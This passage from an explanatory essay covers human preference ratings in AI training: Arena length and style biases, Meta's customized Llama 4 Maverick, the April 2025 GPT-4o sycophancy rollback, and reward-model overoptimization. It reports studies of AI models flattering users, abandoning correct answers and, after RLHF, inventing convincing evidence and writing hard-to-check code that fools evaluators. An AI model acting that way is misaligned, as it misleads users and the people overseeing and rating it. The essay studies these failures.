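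Comparing answers side by side should protect the ratings from the shifting standards that troubled Wang and Takagi. Chen and colleagues checked this with 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

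The rise also appeared within individual voters, whom Chen and colleagues tracked by network address, so the arrival of pickier voters doesn't fully explain it. The data contain no text, so harder questions might explain part of the rise, but it remained after the researchers allowed for language and difficulty. People apparently came to expect more of chatbots while still ranking them in the same order. Comparisons therefore protect rankings against rising expectations, but not against a preference for long answers.

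### Adjusting the ratings for style

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that then ran the site, introduced an adjustment called style control. It adds the difference in style between the two answers to the rating formula. With length as the only feature, the formula is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}, \qquad z = \frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

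where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models and $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of their answers. Dividing by the total length makes 40 words against 20 a large difference ($z$ = 0.33) and 520 against 500 a small one ($z$ = 0.02). The number $\gamma$ is the value of extra length to voters. The computer estimates it from the votes together with the models' strengths.

Suppose that a wordy model and a terse model meet 1,000 times:

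| | Votes | Wordy model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Wordy model's answer is twice as long | 800 | 440 (55%) |
| Answers are equally long | 200 | 90 (45%) |
| All votes | 1,000 | 530 (53%) |

The wordy model won 53% of the votes, so the plain formula puts it 21 points ahead. The extended formula attributes the difference between 45% and 55% to length and compares the models as if their answers were always equally long, which puts the wordy model 35 points behind.

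An effect of this size is realistic. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analyzed votes between chatbot answers and found that an answer 2.7 times as long won 13.9 percentage points more often, or about 10 points for a doubling in length. Answers that took longer to appear than others of similar length got no detectable advantage, so voters didn't seem to mistake slowness for effort.

LMSYS controlled for length and for the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages, after putting the features on a comparable scale. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore came from length, because answers with lists tend to be longer.

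The adjustment moved some models a long way in the overall ranking:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

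These jumps in rank exaggerate the changes in score. Five models shared sixth place, so their scores were close and a modest change could move one of them past many others. The Gemini model rose when LMSYS adjusted for length and fell when it adjusted for formatting, so the ranking also depends on which features the analyst counts as style.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and promoted the second place that one of them, Maverick, had won on the Arena. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Meta acknowledged the version on the site was an "experimental chat version". The version that people could download was a different one.

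LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, in which it consistently gave longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a version customized "to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its policies. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

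heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labeled the model "Experimental". Meta also denied having trained Llama 4 on test questions, which is a different accusation.

With style control, the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth. It should have fallen much further if length and formatting had been its only advantages over the standard version. Voters may have liked its extreme style more than the average coefficients account for, or it may have been better at conversation.

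Tone may have helped too. Arena's *Sentiment Control* also adjusted for the number of emojis in each answer and for its tone, as classified by an AI model. The experimental Maverick and Grok-3 dropped, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena explains the second result by requests such as "Roast me", where the tone was part of what the visitor had asked for.

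The rank misled people who took it as a guide to the model they could download, but nothing suggests that the voters were wrong about which answers they liked.

### Choosing the best of many private versions

Meta had also tested 27 private models on the Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The paper also counted ten from Google between January and March 2025. A company could test versions anonymously and make public only the one that scored best. In effect, Meta ran one generation of an interactive genetic algorithm, with 27 candidates and a crowd of raters.

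The winner of such a test may be the version voters like most, or it may have been lucky. To measure the luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that chance alone would produce less often.

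The two sides disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues describe a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, though their summary of findings gives about 100 points from ten. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has marked the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until it has collected enough votes after their release.

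Fresh votes correct for luck but not for voters' tastes. If one of the 27 versions wins because visitors like its headings and emojis, new visitors will probably like them too. The Decoder reports that the Arena's operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps companies adapt models to millions of people's preferences. This selection helps people who use the ranking to find a pleasant chatbot, but it helps those who want accurate answers only if visitors favor accuracy when they vote.

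Singh and colleagues also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that an AI judge scores this test, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the site and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on it.

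### When a longer answer is better

Voters may have good reason to prefer longer answers. LMSYS points out that a step-by-step explanation may make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The coefficient for length then combines the value of the explanation with any preference for length itself, and style control removes both from the model's score. If the wordy model in the example won more often because its longer answers explained more, the original ranking was fairer.

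The same kind of regression is more convincing when the feature cannot affect quality, such as whether an answer appears on the left or the right. In May 2026 Arena began including votes from comparisons it inserts into ordinary chats, and found that these voters favored the answer on the left. Arena could treat the coefficient for position as bias and remove it.

Length and quality are sometimes so closely correlated that a regression can't separate their effects. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers compared legal documents that an AI model had written at three intended levels of quality. They chose the document meant to be better about 67% of the time. But that document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the lawyers' choices can't show whether they were responding to quality or length.

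The effect of style on votes also varies between tasks. In August 2025 the Arena stopped adjusting its ranking of search systems for style, because style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat.

Comparing answers from the same model at least rules out the possibility that longer answers win only because better models write more. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analyzed people's ratings while holding the request, the model and the answer's position constant. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 points for relevance to the request and 1.93 for lists and headings. A model's longer answers may still be more helpful than its shorter ones.

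Studies with a separate measure of quality give better evidence that a surface feature influences preferences. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between answers to clinical questions with scores for safety-critical qualities. The preferred answers were systematically longer but tended to score lower on those qualities. This is also a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the longer answers won because they were safer.

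Voters may also use length as a shortcut. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's version of the Arena, warns that some people may not read both answers carefully before voting. These voters can still see at a glance which answer is longer.

### Tests with the same content in different words

Researchers can separate length from quality by preparing answers in which they control both. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models this way on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 to 180 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer, averaging 477 words. A reward model that responds only to correctness should score the padded and unpadded correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

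An older reward model did no better than chance when the two answers were of similar length, but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. It was apparently responding to length rather than mathematics. Several newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

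Fein and colleagues tested how hedging affects scores by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the one without the hedge significantly higher. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. An AI system trained on these scores would be rewarded for sounding certain even when it is likely to be wrong.

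These experiments tested reward models, not people, and the models' lower scores for hedging may not come only from raters. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, cautious wording changed people's ratings by only 0.05 points, while refusals and disclaimers lowered them by 2.14.

AI models used as judges also favor longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI models judged answers to medical questions, and answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher in one dataset and up to 3 places higher in another.

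Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining the reward models. They compared a model's internal activity on padded and concise answers, found the direction in which it differed, and removed the activity along that direction before the model computed its score. This narrowed the score gap between padded and concise answers without making the model less accurate. The method also worked for hedging, but flattery and a preference for the style of particular AI models were harder to remove.

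*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that when an AI system can no longer raise its score by writing more, training may instead push it to sound more confident or to agree with the user. It also warns that a uniform penalty on length can remove useful information.

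## Flattery and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Flattery is harder for a program to measure than an answer's word count or number of headings, because praise or agreement is excessive only if the user doesn't deserve it. Researchers call such flattery sycophancy, and it includes praising poor work, agreeing with false claims, and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

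About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gives more detail about training and testing.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering people and also, in OpenAI's words, "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

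The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. In one of these changes, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the signals it already used in reinforcement learning. Much like a "g" in GenJam, a thumbs-up is one person's immediate reaction, given without an alternative to compare.

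Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked flattery. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. The testers didn't explicitly flag flattery during hands-on testing.

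OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a few people's impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it measured approval a second time. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and how people use the model. If training has made a model better at earning a thumbs-up, the trial results will look good whether or not the answers have improved. The blind ratings of DarwinTunes loops had the same limitation.

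### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI was less certain about what caused the flattery than about what it had put into the update, how the tests came out and why it went ahead. In its first account, it said plainly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, it called its explanation an early assessment and said that each of the changes "may have played a part". It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

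Neither account reports an experiment that would settle this, such as retraining the same update without the thumbs ratings. But changes could pass separate tests and still fail together. For example, a balanced answer might score 0.14 points higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes might reduce this lead by 0.08. Either change alone would leave the balanced answer 0.06 points ahead, but both together would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02, and training would begin to reinforce it.

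The thumbs ratings are a plausible cause because people give them before they know how good the advice was. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with her brother, and the chatbot tells her that she is right and owes him no apology. She feels better and clicks thumbs-up. If the quarrel drags on for months, she is unlikely to change her rating, and her brother can't rate the answer. Her rating accurately reflects how the answer felt, but the model is trained without any information about what happened next.

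### How much raters favor agreement

Researchers had found signs of this problem in preference labels well before the update. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When the researchers questioned an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To see whether raters had encouraged such behavior, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicted the rater's choice from these features. It predicted the choice correctly for 71.3% of new pairs, nearly as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

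No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favored truthful answers.

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to judge both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

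The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the less agreeable one. A general human weakness for flattery can't explain this difference, which seems to depend on who the raters are, which conversations they see and what they have to judge.

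Even a small preference can have a large effect once training optimizes for it. If raters choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward only 0.24 higher. Now suppose that a system either agrees with a user or corrects her, and that training penalizes distance from the original model with strength $\beta$. With the usual measure of distance, known as KL divergence, the best the system can do is to change its odds of agreeing as follows:

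$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = \frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}} \times e^{\,g/\beta}$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers that agree and $g$ is the reward gap. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of $e^{2.4}$, or about 11. A system that used to agree 30% of the time would then agree 83% of the time, or 98% with $\beta$ = 0.05.

Training can also reduce flattery. If the correction earns 0.3 points for being truthful, it scores 0.06 higher than the agreeing answer, and with $\beta$ = 0.1 the share of agreeing answers falls from 30% to 19%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarize a formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues that leads to a similar condition: to a first approximation, training increases flattery if, among the answers the system already gives, those that endorse the user's view earn a higher average reward than the others.

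Real reward models seem to be near the point where optimizing against them could either increase or reduce flattery. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of flattery became less common. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, two kinds became more common, one of which was giving more positive feedback on texts that users said they liked.

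They also tested the reward model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored an answer that endorsed the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. Some of that gap may reflect length and detail, because the plain corrections gave no explanation, while the flattering answers were the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

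Crowdworkers also preferred the explained corrections overall, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, but they had an advantage over a user clicking a thumbs-up because the misconceptions weren't their own.

### Approval of convincing but wrong answers

For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues chose tasks with known right answers so that they could measure quality separately from approval, which the researchers behind DarwinTunes and Picbreeder could not do.

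In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers used 250 questions per task to compare each model before and after reinforcement learning. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes per question, and could run them. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

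For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests. They chose simple tests because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

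| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators hadn't become lazier, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead in a control run, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

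The trained models made their errors harder to detect without flattering anyone. In the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence, such as quotations with precise statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, they wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading but passed simple tests. One such program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

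The time limit probably made the evaluators easier to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read in full. The models were also small even for 2024. But many people who rate chatbot answers also work under time pressure, and users who click thumbs-up may not check the answer at all.

### Measurements of flattery in 2026

After the rollback, OpenAI announced it would add tests for flattery to its release process and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even if user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to users' long-term satisfaction. The two accounts were written too early to show whether these plans worked.

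*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models in September 2026 and found that flattery was still common. One AI model played a user who pressed for agreement over five messages, for example by citing anxiety about a performance review while asking for help to justify manipulated data, and another AI model judged the replies. The share of conversations with at least one sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and was 27.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About a third of the failures were severe, and 94% of them came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed most of them.

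These rates don't show how often flattery occurs in everyday use. The researchers built two versions of each scenario and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on only one of them, kept that one. This made the test harder, particularly for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash itself, which was among the eight models. They also didn't test the GPT-4o of 2025, so the results can't show how far OpenAI has improved. (Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test.)

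Instructions alone can greatly reduce flattery. When Pulipaka and colleagues added a system prompt that put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's to 7.4%. But the replies became colder. In separate conversations testing whether models acknowledged the feelings and circumstances users had shared, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A third prompt, asking for both accuracy and warmth, reduced Gemini's flattery failure rate to 24.9% without making it colder, although the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules.

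Other tests give very different rankings. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), an earlier Gemini Flash model was the least sycophantic of 17 models. It reversed its stance on 5.3% of topics, compared with 55.7% for Mistral-7B. Among the 12 models with LMArena scores, those with higher scores were less sycophantic. This is evidence against the idea that voters mainly reward flattery, though stronger models may win votes for other reasons.

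Flattery does not necessarily decline with each new model generation. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The increase from 2.0 to 2.5 was statistically clear but small, and 3.0 only returned to roughly the level of 2.0.

### What flattery does to users

Controlled studies support the idea that flattery can earn approval while doing harm elsewhere. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had judged that the writer was. Eleven AI models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

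They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Half talked to a model that the researchers had made about as sycophantic as leading commercial systems. These people rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did and were about 10% less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers about 9% higher in quality, according to the 2025 preprint, and were more inclined to use the model again. A thumbs-up would record their satisfaction but not their reduced willingness to apologize.

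The study measured people's intentions, not their actions. In a related experiment with invented conflicts, the reply's tone, whether warm or machine-like, made no significant difference to people's judgements or intentions. An adjustment for tone, like the Arena's, might therefore miss harmful agreement.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters with a sycophantic model every other day, and others with a neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic model ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. Neither a rating of a single answer nor a short user trial could have detected this effect.

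In another of their experiments, 500 people briefly tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model without being told which was which. The sycophantic model was the one that 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to, compared with the 33% expected by chance. These people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. At least some users seem to notice the difference and choose according to what they want from the conversation.

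### Sources of flattery other than human ratings

Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined this in three small models whose developers had published a version from every stage of training. They ran three tests of flattery on each model at each stage, which gave nine comparisons.

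After learning from ordinary text and examples of good answers, the models already showed at least 92% of the flattery they would show after training on preference labels. That training increased flattery in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the largest increases, 11.7 points on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came from a later stage of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

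Human ratings may still have played an indirect part. Many of the example answers were written by stronger AI models that had themselves been through preference training. The preferred answers in the preference data also tended to be more sycophantic than the rejected ones, according to a measure based on the models' internal activity. A result about where flattery first comes from also doesn't explain why one version of GPT-4o was so much more flattering than the one before. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that the evidence from such cases is mostly observational and often can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

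AI judges can introduce flattery as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning flattery. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers picked 20 values likely to encourage flattery and trained two versions of a small model for each, one with instructions that emphasized the value and one with instructions that favored its opposite. The models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to favor the opposites. With 20 values picked at random, emphasizing the value sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

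Flattery can also increase without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of seven percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. These results make OpenAI's suspicion about memory more plausible, although the profiles were synthetic and OpenAI had long since withdrawn the April 2025 version of GPT-4o.

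## Which differences between the two settings matter

Similar judgements can have very different consequences. A "g" in GenJam made one measure of music a little more likely to survive in one soloist, while the thumbs ratings in ChatGPT helped train a model that hundreds of millions of people used. The table compares the main cases from both fields:

| Case | Judgements collected | Evaluations made by a model | Who judged, and for whom | Independent measure of success |
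|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takagi's face program | Up to 100 scores per search | None (predictions only sorted the screen) | Test subjects, matching a target face | No, mostly questionnaires |
| Başkent's hearing experiment | About 120 comparisons per run | None | Listeners with normal hearing, in place of patients | Yes, how well they understood speech |
| GenJam | Keystrokes over a dozen or so generations | None in use | Usually one mentor, by personal taste | No |
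| GP-Music | 200 ratings | Up to 25,000 | One user, by personal taste | No |
| Active IGA, synthetic speech | Seven choices to start, more in each round | One automatic search per round | Listeners, by ear | No |
| TAU | None from people; a simulated user saw about 23 screens of 15 designs | 1,875 per screen | A formula | Yes, closeness to a square |
| DarwinTunes | 85,533 ratings | None | 6,931 visitors, for a shared population | No, only blind ratings |
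| Picbreeder | Selections over about 20 generations per picture | None | Each visitor, by personal taste | No |
| 2017 experiment | 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per game | All of the agent's practice | Contractors, following instructions | Yes, the task's true score |
| InstructGPT | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | Answers to 31,000 more prompts | About 40 contractors, for the model's users | Partly: other raters and standard tests |
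| Chatbot Arena | Millions of votes | None | Visitors, on their own requests | No |
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs ratings from ChatGPT users | Answers throughout reinforcement learning | Users, on their own conversations | None that tracked flattery |

Only the hearing experiment, TAU and the 2017 experiment had a direct measure of the goal that didn't depend on anyone's approval. In all three, the researchers chose a task whose answer they already knew. In the other studies, the evidence of improvement is largely that people liked the results.

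### How hard the search pushes on a score

The two settings differ most in the third column. In a plain IGA, a person has judged every candidate that reproduces. GP-Music's network made 125 evaluations for each human rating, and in the 2017 experiment people saw less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Whether relying this heavily on a learned score is dangerous depends on what the score gets wrong.

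Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's quality and its length, where length is a pure surface feature. Quality and length are independent, follow the same bell curve, and are measured in standard deviations from the average answer. The highest of 10 values from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 lies 3.24 above it, by a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). The score has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest-scoring of 10 answers averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.2, with quality and length contributing about 1.1 each.

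| Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | Its quality | Its length | Its quality if excess length does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | −0.3 |

In the third column, quality keeps rising even though half of the score is irrelevant to it. A perfect judge would have found an answer with a quality of 3.24 among the 1,000, so the search misses some of the available quality but doesn't make the answers worse. The last column changes only the assumption about length, which is harmless up to one standard deviation above the average and then lowers quality by two points for each further standard deviation. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10 answers still helps, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 is slightly worse than an answer picked at random.

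Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, proved the general point behind the third column, that expected quality always rises with the score if quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves. Quality can fall only if the feature does harm at high levels, as in the last column, or if the errors break those assumptions.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) considered heavy-tailed reward errors, where enormous mistakes are much more common than under a bell curve. With such errors, a system can reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model, even with a penalty for straying from that model. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, which is reassuring, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

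The size of the errors can also depend on whether the answer is right. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) studied problems with a correct answer in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Wrong answers may score lower on average but vary more, in which case the highest-scoring wrong answer eventually beats the highest-scoring correct one as the search grows. Suppose correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. By their rough formula, the wrong answers catch up when the search includes about seven answers. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, it takes about 3,000. A small difference in the reward model can therefore determine whether a search of a given size is safe.

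How far a search moves between human judgements seems to matter more for overoptimization than the total number of candidates. DarwinTunes ran for 2,513 generations, but listeners rated new loops in every one, so they could steer the search away from anything they disliked. Plain IGAs never let the search move far between judgements, so they can't have shown much overoptimization. Its absence from their records is therefore no reason to expect that people training reward models will avoid it.

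### The overoptimization curves

GP-Music's results couldn't show whether further search made the tunes worse. Gao and colleagues tested the same question with language models. Paying people to judge outputs at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they kept a tenth of these for testing and trained smaller reward models on the rest. They then either selected answers that the small models scored highly or trained a system to produce such answers, and scored the results with the gold model.

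The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small models' scores continued to rise. Two formulas fitted the gold score, one for picking the best of $n$ answers and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The number $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality rises at the start, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the reward model's mistakes reduce it later. (The strength of the penalty for straying from the original model is also written $\beta$, but it is a different quantity.) Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

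For the best of $n$ answers, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the gain can be calculated for any $n$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, choosing from 10 answers gains 0.83. The gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 answers, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula for the gain from searches of up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000, which tested it much better than fitting a curve afterwards would have.

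They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better among the labeled examples, the reward model may keep scoring answers higher as they get longer, without limit. The fall was smaller with larger reward models and with more labels. A penalty for moving away from the original model only had the effect of stopping early and gave no better quality at the same distance, though they suspect this depended on their settings.

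The gold model's ratings were consistent and unaffected by fatigue or changing standards, but quality still fell. Overoptimization can therefore happen without a bad rater, and fixing every problem Takagi raised would not have prevented it.

Researchers have since found similar curves elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a system directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that results improved and then worsened as reward models chose among more answers to math problems, but kept improving under a more pessimistic selection rule. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four theoretically possible outcomes of stronger selection: quality may improve steadily, rise and then fall,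 fall and then rise, or decline from the start.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether fresh labels prevent overoptimization. They trained a small language model in four rounds, and before each round a simulated rater labeled the model's latest answers. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, though a little remained after the fourth, and most versions gained little after the third. Reward models trained on the labels from all rounds did much better than those trained only on the latest. Christiano and colleagues had discarded old labels in their game experiments, so whether to keep them probably depends on how quickly the system's behavior changes.

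### More data and pretrained models

The networks of the 1990s may have disappointed simply because they were small and had little data to learn from. GP-Music's network had 100 ratings. Even in 2012, each of the three networks in Hornby and Bongard's TAU had only seven hidden units. Gao and colleagues' reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Reward models today also usually start from a language model trained on a huge amount of text, so they don't have to learn what a sentence or an argument is from ratings alone.

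This is a good reason not to use early failures to predict later results. Gao and colleagues found that their reward models hardly beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and larger models needed nearly as many. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not. By that standard, GP-Music's network had too little data to succeed. But the threshold doesn't apply to every task, because Christiano and colleagues taught simulated robots to move with 700 comparisons per task.

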